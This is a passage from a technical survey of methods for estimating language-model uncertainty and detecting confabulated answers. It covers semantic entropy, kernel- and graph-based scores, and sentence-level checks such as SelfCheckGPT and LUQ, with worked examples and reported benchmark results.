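Finely tuning the cutoff also helps little with so few samples. When entropy is computed from the number of answers in each group, four answers can produce only five values: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39. Any cutoff between 0.69 and 1.04 therefore has the same effect. Ten answers allow at most 42 values. The classifier's own threshold matters more, because a slight change in probabilities can turn "entailment" into "neutral" and move an answer into a group of its own.

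Neither rule is right for every question. "Poland" is a complete answer for someone who wants the country but too vague for someone who wants the city. A strict reader could also separate "Warsaw" from "Warsaw, Poland", since there is a Warsaw in Indiana, and the entropy would then reach its maximum of 1.39. In a real example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method put the year and the full date into different groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the exact day was probably irrelevant.

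### Groups that depend on order

Comparing each answer with only one member of a group is safe if equivalence is transitive, that is, if A means the same as C whenever A means the same as B and B the same as C. A classifier's decisions may not be transitive even though real equivalence is, so Kuhn and colleagues concede that the groups can depend on the order of the comparisons. But they report that the decisions usually looked clear-cut when they inspected them, which fits the classifier's accuracy of over 90% on short answers.

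That reply works for the strict rule but not for the looser one, which can break transitivity even with a perfect classifier. "Poland" is compatible with both "Warsaw" and "Kraków", but the two cities contradict each other. If "Poland" comes first, both cities join its group and the entropy is 0. If the order is "Warsaw", "Kraków", "Poland", the cities form separate groups, "Poland" joins one of them, and the entropy is 0.64. Repeating the grouping in several orders would reveal such cases with little extra computation, because the program can reuse the classifier's stored results.

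### Meanings that few samples miss

If a meaning has a probability of 0.1, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time. The calculation then treats the observed groups as the only ones, so the entropy comes out too low on average. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this bias by comparing entropy estimates from small samples with the entropy from 100 samples. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of species in an area from a sample that misses some of them. The corresponding unknown for a language model is the semantic alphabet size, the number of different meanings it could produce for a question.

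The estimate relies on singletons, the groups with only one answer. Many singletons suggest that further sampling would turn up more new meanings. With n samples, k groups and f singletons, the Good–Turing estimates are

coverage = 1 − f/n

alphabet size = k / coverage.

Coverage is the share of probability that the observed meanings account for. It equals the share of meanings observed only if all meanings are equally likely, so the alphabet size is a rough estimate.

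To correct the entropy, one multiplies each group's observed share by the coverage, which leaves room for unseen meanings. If q is the reduced share of a group, the Chao–Shen formula is

H = −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability q appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives rare groups extra weight, to make up for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed.

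For the Curie answers under the strict rule, n is 4, k is 3 and f is 2. Coverage is 0.5, the estimated alphabet size is 6, and the entropy rises from 1.04 to 1.76. Under the looser rule, coverage is 0.75, the estimated alphabet size is about 2.7, and the entropy rises from 0.56 to 0.89. The correction therefore widens the gap between the rules from 0.48 to 0.87 nats. If the classifier wrongly splits off an answer, it creates a singleton, which the formula treats as evidence of unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues take the groups as given and acknowledge that wrong splits can push the estimate too high.

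The Good–Turing estimate just equals the number of observed groups when there are no singletons, and it requires division by zero when every answer is a singleton. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a graded count of groups from Lin and colleagues, which uses entailment probabilities instead of labels and can be fractional. Their hybrid estimate is the larger of the two, or the graded count alone if every answer is a singleton.

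With ten samples, the hybrid correction came closer to the 100-sample entropy than the uncorrected count did in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The results were less clear when 11 uncertainty scores were ranked by how well they found errors. The corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, while both ordinary versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The hybrid alphabet size, which uses no entropy formula, ranked between first and fourth. Entropy without any grouping came third or fourth, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments of 2023 and 2024.

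### Keeping track of closeness

Groups record only whether two answers are equivalent. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that "apple" then counts as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house". They replace the groups with a table of similarities between answers, which takes three steps to build:

1. Treat each answer as a node in a graph. For each pair of answers, give entailment 1 point, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and add the points for the two directions. This produces a table of weights, W.
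2. Compute L = D − W, where D holds each node's total weight on its diagonal, and then K = exp(−tL), the heat kernel. Each entry of K measures how much heat placed on one answer would reach another after time t.
3. Rescale K so that every answer has the same value on the diagonal and those values add up to 1.

The uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy of this table, a measure from quantum physics. It applies the usual entropy formula to the eigenvalues λ of the table instead of to group probabilities:

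KLE = −Σ λ ln λ.

If two answers have a similarity of s, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same), the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats when s is 0, 0.33 when s is 0.8, and 0 when s is 1. It therefore falls gradually as the answers become more similar, whereas grouping would make it jump from 0.69 to 0.

With t = 0.3 and the labels expected from a good classifier, the four Curie answers have a Kernel Language Entropy of 1.19 nats. Replacing "Poland" with "Berlin" raises it to 1.31, because "Berlin" contradicts all the other answers. Strict semantic entropy is 1.04 in both cases, so it does not reflect the added conflict. The absolute values of the two scores are not comparable.

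Nikitin and colleagues also prove that their score includes semantic entropy as a special case, because for any set of groups, some similarity table gives the same value. This makes the method more flexible but does not guarantee that the heat kernel finds more errors. They tested 12 models on five question sets, and the heat kernel version beat semantic entropy in most combinations of model and question set. With Llama 2 70B Chat, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on school arithmetic. With Falcon 40B on questions from Google searches, it fell from 0.78 to 0.76. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) later applied the same kind of entropy to the candidate tokens within an answer.

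A simpler way to use closeness comes from Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*. They noticed that longer answers tend to split into more groups. Once each of ten answers has its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always 2.30 nats, no matter how similar the answers are. Their score works directly on the similarity f between answers i and j:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(i, j) / τ).

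The inner sum adds up answer i's similarity to every answer, including itself, and the outer sum averages over all answers. A small τ makes the most similar answers dominate, which reduces the influence of outliers. With τ = 1, four identical answers score −2.39, and four answers with a similarity of 0 to each other score −1.74. Only the ranking of the scores is meaningful. As with Kernel Language Entropy, a suitable choice of f makes the result equal to semantic entropy.

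Across six models, the average AUROC on five question sets was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than for discrete semantic entropy. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it was 0.83 compared with 0.79. These results use the default f, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap rather than entailment. ROUGE-L did better than entailment probabilities when Nguyen and colleagues compared the two on summaries and translations.

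It is also unclear how much the formula itself contributes to the reported gain. When τ is large, the score ranks questions almost exactly as the average similarity between their answers would. Yet at τ = 100 the score still reached an AUROC of 0.83 with Phi-3-mini, while average word overlap, tested separately as a baseline, reached only 0.75. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from some difference in how the two were computed.

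### Replacing entailment with embeddings

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) groups answers without an entailment classifier. It converts each answer, together with the question, into an embedding and groups the embeddings with K-medoids, which chooses K of the answers as centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. The program tries several values of K, rejects any result with a loosely packed group, and looks for groups that are compact and far apart. It then computes semantic entropy from token probabilities as before.

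The test covered four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on five question sets. The new score had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Many of the gains were small. On TriviaQA, the new score had an AUROC of 0.796 with Falcon, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy, and 0.801 with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.784. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03.

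The embedding method also had an advantage in the comparison. Raveendran and colleagues tuned two of its settings separately for each model and question set, choosing from 450 combinations the one with the highest AUROC on answers with known correctness. The entailment method needs no such labels. The results suggest that embeddings can roughly match entailment when labelled questions are available for tuning, but they don't show that embeddings are better in general.

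A more basic weakness is that the algorithm starts at two groups and allows a single group only if all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten paraphrases of one correct answer would normally fall into at least two groups and receive an entropy above zero, which is the problem semantic entropy was meant to solve. This affects short answers less, because many samples repeat the same words.

The form of the answers may also explain why results for Kernel Language Entropy conflict. It beat semantic entropy in the experiments of Nikitin and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues, who asked for complete sentences, and in those of Hoche and colleagues, who set no limit on length. Nguyen and colleagues asked for answers that were as brief as possible, and the heat kernel version did not beat discrete semantic entropy on any of their six models. With the same instruction, Raveendran and colleagues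 found semantic entropy ahead in eight of ten combinations for Falcon and LLaMA-2-7B. The models and grading methods also differed, so this is only a likely explanation. It is plausible because full sentences often agree on the main point but differ in detail, which gives a graded measure more to detect than brief answers that either match or don't.

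## Scoring short answers by their average agreement

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers it compares, and in the Marie Curie example one such decision nearly halved the entropy. Lin and colleagues avoid these decisions by using the entailment probabilities directly. They compare every sampled answer with every other one and summarise all the results, without sorting the answers into semantic sets. The method needs only the text of the answers, and two of its three scores also give a confidence for each answer.

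### The table of weights

As in Kernel Language Entropy, each answer is a node in a graph. The weight between two answers is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions:

w(i, j) = ½ [e(i, j) + e(j, i)],

where e(i, j) is the probability that answer i entails answer j. The weight of an answer with itself is 1.

For the four Curie answers, we assume a weight of 0.95 between "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw, Poland", which are almost equivalent. We assume a weight of 0.5 between each of these and "Poland", the average of the entailment scores from city to country (0.9) and from country to city (0.1). The weight between "Paris" and each of the other answers is 0.

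| | "Warsaw" | "She was born in Warsaw, Poland" | "Poland" | "Paris" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.45 |
| "She was born in Warsaw, Poland" | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.45 |
| "Poland" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The row sum is the answer's degree, written d. It shows how well connected the answer is.

### Degree: average agreement

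The simplest score divides each degree by the number of answers, m:

confidence of answer i = dᵢ / m

uncertainty of the question = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m²

An answer's confidence is its average agreement with all the samples, including itself. The uncertainty is the average disagreement over the whole table, which equals one minus the average confidence. In the example, the two Warsaw answers each have a confidence of 0.61, "Poland" has 0.50 and "Paris" has 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.51.

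"Paris" gets 0.25 only because the average includes its agreement with itself. With m samples, an answer that agrees with no other always has a confidence of 1/m, which would be 0.05 with 20 samples, so a cutoff chosen for one number of samples does not suit another. The values are also uncalibrated, though Lin and colleagues report that a simple adjustment can largely fix that.

### Eigenvalues: a fractional count of meanings

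The eigenvalue score estimates how many different meanings the answers contain. It belongs to the question as a whole and gives no confidence for a single answer. To compute it:

1. Divide each weight w(i, j) by √(dᵢ dⱼ).
2. Subtract the resulting table from the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives the normalized graph Laplacian, L.
3. Find the eigenvalues of L, λ₁ to λₘ. (Each is the factor by which L stretches a particular list of numbers, its eigenvector, without otherwise changing it.)
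4. Add up the amounts by which they fall short of 1:

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

The Curie table has eigenvalues of 0, 0, 0.70 and 0.98, so the score is 1 + 1 + 0.30 + 0.02, or about 2.3 meanings. Strict grouping gives three groups and the looser rule gives two. If "Berlin" replaces "Poland" and has no support from the other answers, the score rises to 3.0, while strict grouping still gives three groups.

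When no eigenvalue exceeds 1, as in this example, the score is the sum of 1/d over all answers, which here is 1/2.45 + 1/2.45 + 1/2 + 1/1. An isolated answer therefore counts as one meaning, as do four identical answers together, since each contributes a quarter.

The same reasoning shows why the score equals the number of groups when all weights are 0 or 1. Suppose that two answers have a weight of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. In a group of k answers, every degree is k, so step 1 turns each weight within the group into 1/k. Multiplying a list of k numbers by the k × k block of these weights replaces each number with the list's average. A list of equal numbers stays the same, which gives one eigenvalue of 1. A list that sums to zero becomes all zeros, which gives k − 1 eigenvalues of 0. After the subtraction in step 2, the group has one eigenvalue of 0 and k − 1 eigenvalues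 of 1, so it adds 1 to the score whatever its size.

Lin and colleagues justify the score with the more general theorem that the number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of connected parts of the graph. The score need not be a whole number, because eigenvalues between 0 and 1 also add to it. Suppose "Poland" has a weight of 1 with both "Warsaw" and "Kraków", but the two cities have a weight of 0 with each other. The graph has one connected part, but the score is 1.5. That seems a reasonable compromise here, because the result of grouping these answers depends on their order.

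Lin and colleagues asked a language model which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in. They judged that the ten answers had two or three meanings, and the score was slightly above 2. When they asked what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, the answers were more varied and the score was almost 6.

### Eccentricity: distance from the centre

The third score places the answers in space. Each eigenvector of L contains one number per answer, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues can serve as coordinates. Answers that support each other usually end up close together. If vᵢ is the position of answer i and v̄ is the average position,

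confidence of answer i = −‖vᵢ − v̄‖

uncertainty of the question = √(Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²).

The confidence falls as an answer moves away from the centre, and the uncertainty measures how far the answers spread overall.

The user has to choose the cutoff below which eigenvalues count as small. With a cutoff of 0.5, the Curie answers have two coordinates. "Paris" is 0.87 from the centre, each Warsaw answer is 0.30 and "Poland" is 0.27, so "Poland" gets a slightly higher confidence score than "Warsaw". With a cutoff of 0.8, the answers have a third coordinate, and "Poland" and "Paris" are both 0.87 from the centre, while the Warsaw answers are at 0.50. Such jumps are probably smaller with 20 answers than with four, but they make eccentricity harder to interpret than degree.

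Lin and colleagues chose the cutoff from six values between 0.4 and 0.9, using 1,000 questions with known answers. They used the same questions to choose the NLI classifier's temperature, which controls how extreme its probabilities are. The scores as tested therefore depended on some labelled data, although the formulas do not require any.

### What the experiments found

Lin and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from four models, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter versions of OPT and LLaMA. They used 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, 7,983 from CoQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, a harder set of real search queries. They repeated each experiment ten times, each time tuning on a different random set of 1,000 questions and testing on the rest.

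The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting whether an individual answer was correct, averaged over the three question sets. Each of the first three scores has a single value for all 20 answers to a question, while the last two are confidences for individual answers.

| Model | Number of groups | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue score | Eccentricity confidence | Degree confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
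| LLaMA | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| OPT | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | Not available | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

For LLaMA and OPT, confidence predicted correctness much better than uncertainty did. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.95 for degree confidence and 0.86 for the eigenvalue score. The advantage nearly disappeared for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and with GPT-3.5 on CoQA, degree confidence did worse, with 0.69 against 0.72 for uncertainty. The general claim that confidence is more reliable is therefore too strong for these two models, which are the better ones.

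The likely reason is that these models rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. The AUARC ceilings that Lin and colleagues calculated support this. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the highest possible AUARC is 87.0% when each question gets one score and 91.2% when each answer gets its own. For Llama 2 the two ceilings are 96.5% and 96.9%, and for GPT-3.5 they are 99.1% and 99.2%, so scoring answers individually could add almost nothing. Llama 2's sampling temperature was also only 0.6, compared with 1 for the others, so its answers were likely to vary less.

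The scores also worked well as measures of uncertainty. When Lin and colleagues ranked whole questions by the expected accuracy of their answers, the best of the three scores had a higher AUARC than semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset where token probabilities were available. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, degree uncertainty reached 85.3%, compared with 79.2% for semantic entropy and a ceiling of 87.0%. The exception was Llama 2 on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy scored about one percentage point higher.

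Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. In the same LLaMA experiment, degree uncertainty raised the AUARC from 61% without any score to 79.9% with three samples, 82.5% with five, 84.3% with ten and 85.3% with 20. When Lin and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5, the answers differed less, and semantic entropy generally did better than the new scores until there were about ten samples. Comparing all 20 answers took the classifier about 0.8 seconds per question, while the model took 2 to 11 seconds to write them.

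The entailment probability did better overall than other measures of similarity, but not in every case. On Natural Questions with LLaMA, degree confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 with the entailment probability, only slightly higher than the 0.82 with word overlap. With the non-contradiction probability, it was 0.73. With GPT-3.5 on the same questions, non-contradiction did best at 0.69, followed by entailment at 0.68 and word overlap at 0.64.

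### The objection to averaging

All three scores start from weights that average the two directions of entailment. Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* that entailment is a one-way relation and that averaging discards its direction.

An answer's confidence could instead be the average probability that the samples entail it, counting only that direction. Among the Curie answers, "Poland" would then have a confidence of 0.70, because it is true if either Warsaw answer is true. "Warsaw" would have only 0.51, because "Poland" hardly supports it. Degree confidence reverses the order, with 0.50 for "Poland" and 0.61 for "Warsaw". The one-way version is better for estimating how likely an answer is to be true, although it favors vague answers.

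Da and colleagues propose a different remedy, a new uncertainty score for the whole question. They keep both directions of entailment in the table and divide each row by its sum, so each entry becomes the probability that a random walk moves from one answer to another. They then subtract this table from the identity matrix and, as Lin and colleagues do, add up the amounts by which eigenvalues fall below 1. If entailment were equally strong in both directions, the two calculations would give the same result.

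If entailment is 0.9 from city to country and 0.1 in reverse, the Curie answers have a directed score of 2.5 instead of 2.3. The walker rarely leaves "Poland", so the country counts as more of a separate meaning. If two of the answers named the country and only one named Warsaw, with "Paris" as before, the directed score would be 2.3. The directed score therefore treats a model that usually names the city as less certain than one that usually names the country, and it isn't obvious why it should.

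The full method has three more components. Da and colleagues add word overlap to the entailment probabilities. They also have Llama 3 rewrite incomplete answers, because two correct answers can look unrelated. For example, when a model was asked how many students became heroes, one answer listed three names and another said that three students had. Llama 3 rewrites the list as a full statement about three students. Finally, they put the directed score and an existing score on the same scale and average them.

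On CoQA with GPT-3.5, the combination had a higher AUROC than each existing score alone:

| Existing score | AUROC alone | AUROC in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 0.510 | 0.666 |
| Eigenvalue score (entailment) | 0.677 | 0.681 |
| Eccentricity (entailment) | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| Degree (entailment) | 0.676 | 0.680 |

The large gain for the number of groups is weak evidence that direction helps, since the existing eigenvalue score alone does better than that combination. The gains over the entailment scores of Lin and colleagues are below 0.01, or about 0.03 in AUARC. Even these small gains could come from word overlap or rewriting, because no experiment changes the direction alone. Rewriting may also create agreement that the original answers did not contain, for example when Llama 3 turns the fragment "Three high" into a sentence about three high school students.

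### Nested groups

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, also use a walker on a directed graph, but they look for groups within groups. Their score for short answers takes four steps:

1. Give each ordered pair of answers a weight equal to the entailment probability plus half the neutral probability.
2. Divide each weight by the total weight leaving that answer, which gives the walker's chance of making each move.
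3. Calculate what share of the time, π, the walker spends on each answer in the long run.
4. Arrange the answers in a tree of nested groups, and keep merging or combining branches as long as this lowers the structural entropy,

H = −Σ (g / vol) log₂ (V / V⁺).

The sum runs over every branch of the tree. V is the walker's total flow into the answers on a branch, V⁺ is the same quantity for the larger branch that contains it, and g is the part of V that comes from outside the branch. The constant vol is the total weight going into and out of all the answers. The result is lower when the walker tends to stay within clearly separated groups, because its path then has a shorter description. Two sets of answers with the same number of groups can therefore have different scores if the groups in one set form a neat hierarchy.

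With a tree of only one layer, the score is the ordinary entropy of π. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any grouping, a suitable graph makes this equal to semantic entropy. On a graph of the raw answers, however, the one-layer score has a serious weakness, because it is the same whether ten answers all entail each other or are all neutral towards each other. Step 2 removes the overall strength of the support, so in both cases the walker spends equal time on each answer and the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum. Deeper trees have to correct for this, perhaps through vol, which is larger when the answers support each other. The scores of Lin and colleagues avoid the problem because each answer has a fixed weight of 1 with itself, against which the other weights can be compared.

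In practice the deeper trees did well. Zhao and colleagues drew ten samples per question from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 3 models and tested them on five question sets. Their score had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 16 of the 20 combinations. These are the averages over the five sets:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
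| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The best height for the tree was two layers on two of the question sets and three on the others, so height is another setting to choose. The main comparison leaves out the degree and eigenvalue scores, which makes it hard to say how much the hierarchy adds to a plain average of the same probabilities. (Zhao and colleagues also apply structural entropy to graphs that link claims to long answers.)

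### Separate graphs for implication and contradiction

In July 2026, *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* proposed logical graph uncertainty, which distinguishes answers that differ in detail from answers that conflict. The method starts with the groups that semantic entropy uses and draws an arrow from one group to another if the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first, so arrows run from specific answers to general ones. A group that no other group entails is a root, one of the most specific answers in the set.

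Each root receives its own probability plus that of every group it entails. After rescaling these totals so that they add up to 1, one takes their entropy, called implication graph entropy (IGE). A second graph records which roots contradict each other. If s is the share of pairs of roots that do, the final score is

U = (1 + s) × IGE.

For the Curie answers, the roots are the Warsaw group and "Paris". The Warsaw group entails "Poland" and takes over its probability, so the roots have ¾ and ¼, and the entropy is 0.56. The roots contradict each other, which doubles the score to 1.12. Without the "Paris" answer, only one root would remain and the score would be 0, whereas strict semantic entropy would still be 0.64. For the answers "Warsaw", "Kraków" and "Poland", both cities receive the probability of "Poland" and end up with ½ each, so the score is 1.39 regardless of answer order.

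The method depends on the classifier's labels being logically consistent, and they mostly were. When the classifier found that A entails B and B entails C, it also found that A entails C in 97.0% of 4,863 cases. Of 5,339 contradictions, 92.8% held in both directions.

The tests covered eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four question sets. The largest gain over semantic entropy was with an instruction-tuned version of Falcon on Natural Questions, where AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.735 using implication alone and to 0.752 when contradiction was added. Gains tended to be larger where more questions had answers that implied one another, with a correlation of 0.57. The share of such questions averaged 64% on TriviaQA and 93% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension set.

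Kernel Language Entropy came much closer to matching logical graph uncertainty. When the methods were ranked by AUROC in each combination of model and question set, their average ranks were 1.63 and 1.54, respectively. Logical graph uncertainty did slightly worse than semantic entropy in a few combinations, such as Qwen 3 on TriviaQA (0.862 against 0.866), although *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* claims that it never does worse. These differences are far smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.04. As in the tests of SeSE, the baselines did not include the scores of Lin and colleagues.

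Passing probability from general answers to specific ones can also hide a mistake. Suppose a model is asked where Marie Curie was born and answers "Poland" nine times and, incorrectly, "Kraków" once. "Kraków" entails "Poland", so it is the only root, and the score is 0 even though nine of the ten answers don't mention Kraków. Degree confidence reveals the mistake at least partly. With the weights assumed above, it is 0.95 for "Poland" and 0.55 for "Kraków". Counting only how strongly the samples entail each answer separates them much more clearly, with 0.99 for "Poland" and 0.19 for "Kraków".

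## Multi-sentence answers: checking each sentence against the other samples

Scores that compare whole answers work poorly once an answer runs to several paragraphs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model Yi-34B wrote three biographies of the actor Jonathan Haagensen. The first describes him as a Dane born in Copenhagen in 1979. The other two describe him as a Brazilian from Rio de Janeiro, but one gives his birth year as 1983 and the other as 1974. Scores based on whole answers still indicated low uncertainty, as they did for three biographies of Chadwick Boseman that agree on almost everything.

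### Why comparing whole answers fails

All three Haagensen texts describe a model who became an actor, worked in television and film, and then branched out. A similarity measure applied to the complete texts mostly reflects this shared content, so a few conflicting dates or places hardly lower the score.

Strict entailment has the opposite problem. One biography entails another only if it supports every statement in the other, and each usually mentions some film or award that the other lacks. Two correct biographies therefore usually fail the test in both directions. Each answer would then form its own group, and semantic entropy would reach its maximum, however accurate the answers were.

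The short premises in NLI training data are also a problem because the biographies Zhang and colleagues collected average more than 200 words. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on five datasets and found that it worked on premises longer than those in its training data, but its performance dropped above 400 tokens. Many classifiers also cut off input after 512 tokens, so a fact near the end of a long sample counts as missing.

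Long inputs can also produce false entailment. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used NLI to find summaries that are inconsistent with their source article. In one example, the article didn't support the last of three summary sentences, yet the classifier gave the whole summary an entailment probability of 0.91. When the classifier compared one article sentence with one summary sentence at a time, the highest scores were 0.98 and 0.99 for the first two summary sentences and 0.04 for the unsupported one.

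### SelfCheckGPT: testing the original answer

The solution is to split an answer into sentences and test each one against every sample. SelfCheckGPT did this in 2023 and offered several ways of making the comparison. From the entailment and contradiction logits, E and C, its NLI variant computes

contradiction score = exp(C) / (exp(E) + exp(C)).

The contradiction score is one minus contrasted entailment. Its average over all samples is the sentence's score, which is close to 0 if the samples support the sentence and close to 1 if they contradict it. Averaging the sentence scores gives a score for the whole answer.

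To test it, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators graded all 1,908 sentences and rated 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely made up. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Unlike AUROC, this measure has a chance level equal to the share of sentences that the method should detect.

| Task | Chance | Average token probability | NLI | Asking a language model |
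|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find sentences with any error | 73.0 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Find accurate sentences | 27.0 | 54.0 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Find made-up sentences in passages that are not entirely made up | 29.7 | 38.9 | 45.2 | 53.2 |

The last column comes from a variant that asks ChatGPT whether each sample supports the sentence. It costs more than NLI and is clearly better only on the third task. That task is probably the closest to everyday use, since current models rarely invent an entire answer. NLI was much weaker there than on the other tasks, and BERTScore, which compares texts by matching the embeddings of their words, did slightly better, with 46.0.

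For whole passages, the NLI score had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the human grades, compared with 0.57 for average token probability. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose only to 0.79. The model's own samples were therefore almost as useful as a short reference text, although one paragraph leaves out many facts that a longer passage might contain.

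### LUQ: testing every answer

LUQ, short for "long-text uncertainty quantification", measures support instead of contradiction and extends the test to the samples themselves. Let r be an answer with k sentences, s₁ to sₖ, and let r′ be another answer to the same prompt. P(sⱼ | r′) is the contrasted entailment of sentence sⱼ with r′ as the premise. With n samples plus the original answer, the formulas are

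similarity: S(r, r′) = (1/k) Σⱼ P(sⱼ | r′)

confidence: C(x, r) = (1/n) Σ S(r, r′), summed over the n other answers

uncertainty: U(x) = (1/(n + 1)) Σ [1 − C(x, r)], summed over all n + 1 answers.

Suppose the original answer has two sentences and there are two samples. The first sample supports the sentences with 0.9 and 0.3, the second with 0.8 and 0.1:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Similarity |
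|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Second sample | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.525 |

The original answer's confidence is 0.525. SelfCheckGPT would give it a contradiction score of 0.475, which carries the same information. The column averages show that the second sentence is the doubtful one, which can't be seen from the overall figure.

To get the uncertainty, the program also splits each sample into sentences and tests them against the other two answers. If the samples have confidences of 0.70 and 0.65, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.525 + 0.70 + 0.65) / 3, or 0.375. That is lower than the 0.475 obtained from the original answer alone (1 − 0.525), because the original answer has the least support of the three.

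Scoring the samples as well as the original answer takes more time. With ten samples and ten sentences per answer, the number of comparisons rises from 100 to 1,100.

*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier labelled 40% to 70% of the sentences in generated answers neutral. For biographies, the average probability of that label was above 0.95. Because LUQ discards the neutral class, its scores for these sentences depend on the very small probabilities of the remaining classes.

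LM-Polygraph's version of LUQ can also cause confusion. According to *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.luq*, it applies contrasted entailment to whole answers without splitting them into sentences. LUQ was meant to replace this whole-answer comparison.

### Shortening the premise: LUQ-Pair and sliding windows

LUQ shortens the hypothesis to one sentence, but the premise is still an entire sample. Zhang and colleagues chose a classifier trained on MultiNLI because that dataset's premises are also longer than its hypotheses, but those premises are still far shorter than a biography.

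Experiments by Laban and colleagues suggest this matters. They split each summary into sentences, divided the article into pieces of various sizes, and kept the highest entailment probability that any piece gave for each sentence. The table shows the accuracy in detecting inconsistent summaries, adjusted so that guessing gives 50%. One classifier was trained on MultiNLI alone, and the other on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, a dataset for checking claims against evidence.

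| Premise | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

With the MultiNLI classifier, splitting only the summary barely raised accuracy above the 56.4% reached with both texts whole. Nearly all the improvement came from splitting the article. With the other classifier, the length of the premise made little difference, so better training data may be an alternative to shorter premises. Long premises are probably less of a problem in the LUQ experiments, where the biographies were about half as long as these articles.

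LUQ-Pair splits the samples as well. It compares a sentence with each sentence s′ of a sample and keeps the best match:

P(sⱼ | r′) = max P(sⱼ | s′), over all sentences s′ in r′.

The rest of the calculation stays the same, but Bouchard and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons now grows with the square of the number of sentences. With ten samples and ten sentences per answer, checking the original answer takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100, and the full uncertainty score takes 11,000. Each comparison is shorter, but Luo and colleagues found that the classifier still became a bottleneck.

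Taking the best match misses support that is spread over several sentences. For example, the original answer might say in one sentence that Boseman graduated from Howard University and played Jackie Robinson. A sample that mentions the degree in one sentence and the role in another contains all of this information, but neither of its sentences entails the original sentence.

Taking the maximum can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the original answer gives Haagensen's birth year as 1979 and a sample gives it as 1983. The sample's sentence about his birth might get a contrasted entailment of 0.02, while an unrelated sentence about his modelling gets 0.88 because of how the small non-neutral probabilities split. LUQ-Pair would keep the 0.88. Schuster and colleagues warn of this kind of error in long documents. One of their methods joins the few sentences with the strongest entailment and the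 few with the strongest contradiction, then runs the classifier again on the combined text.

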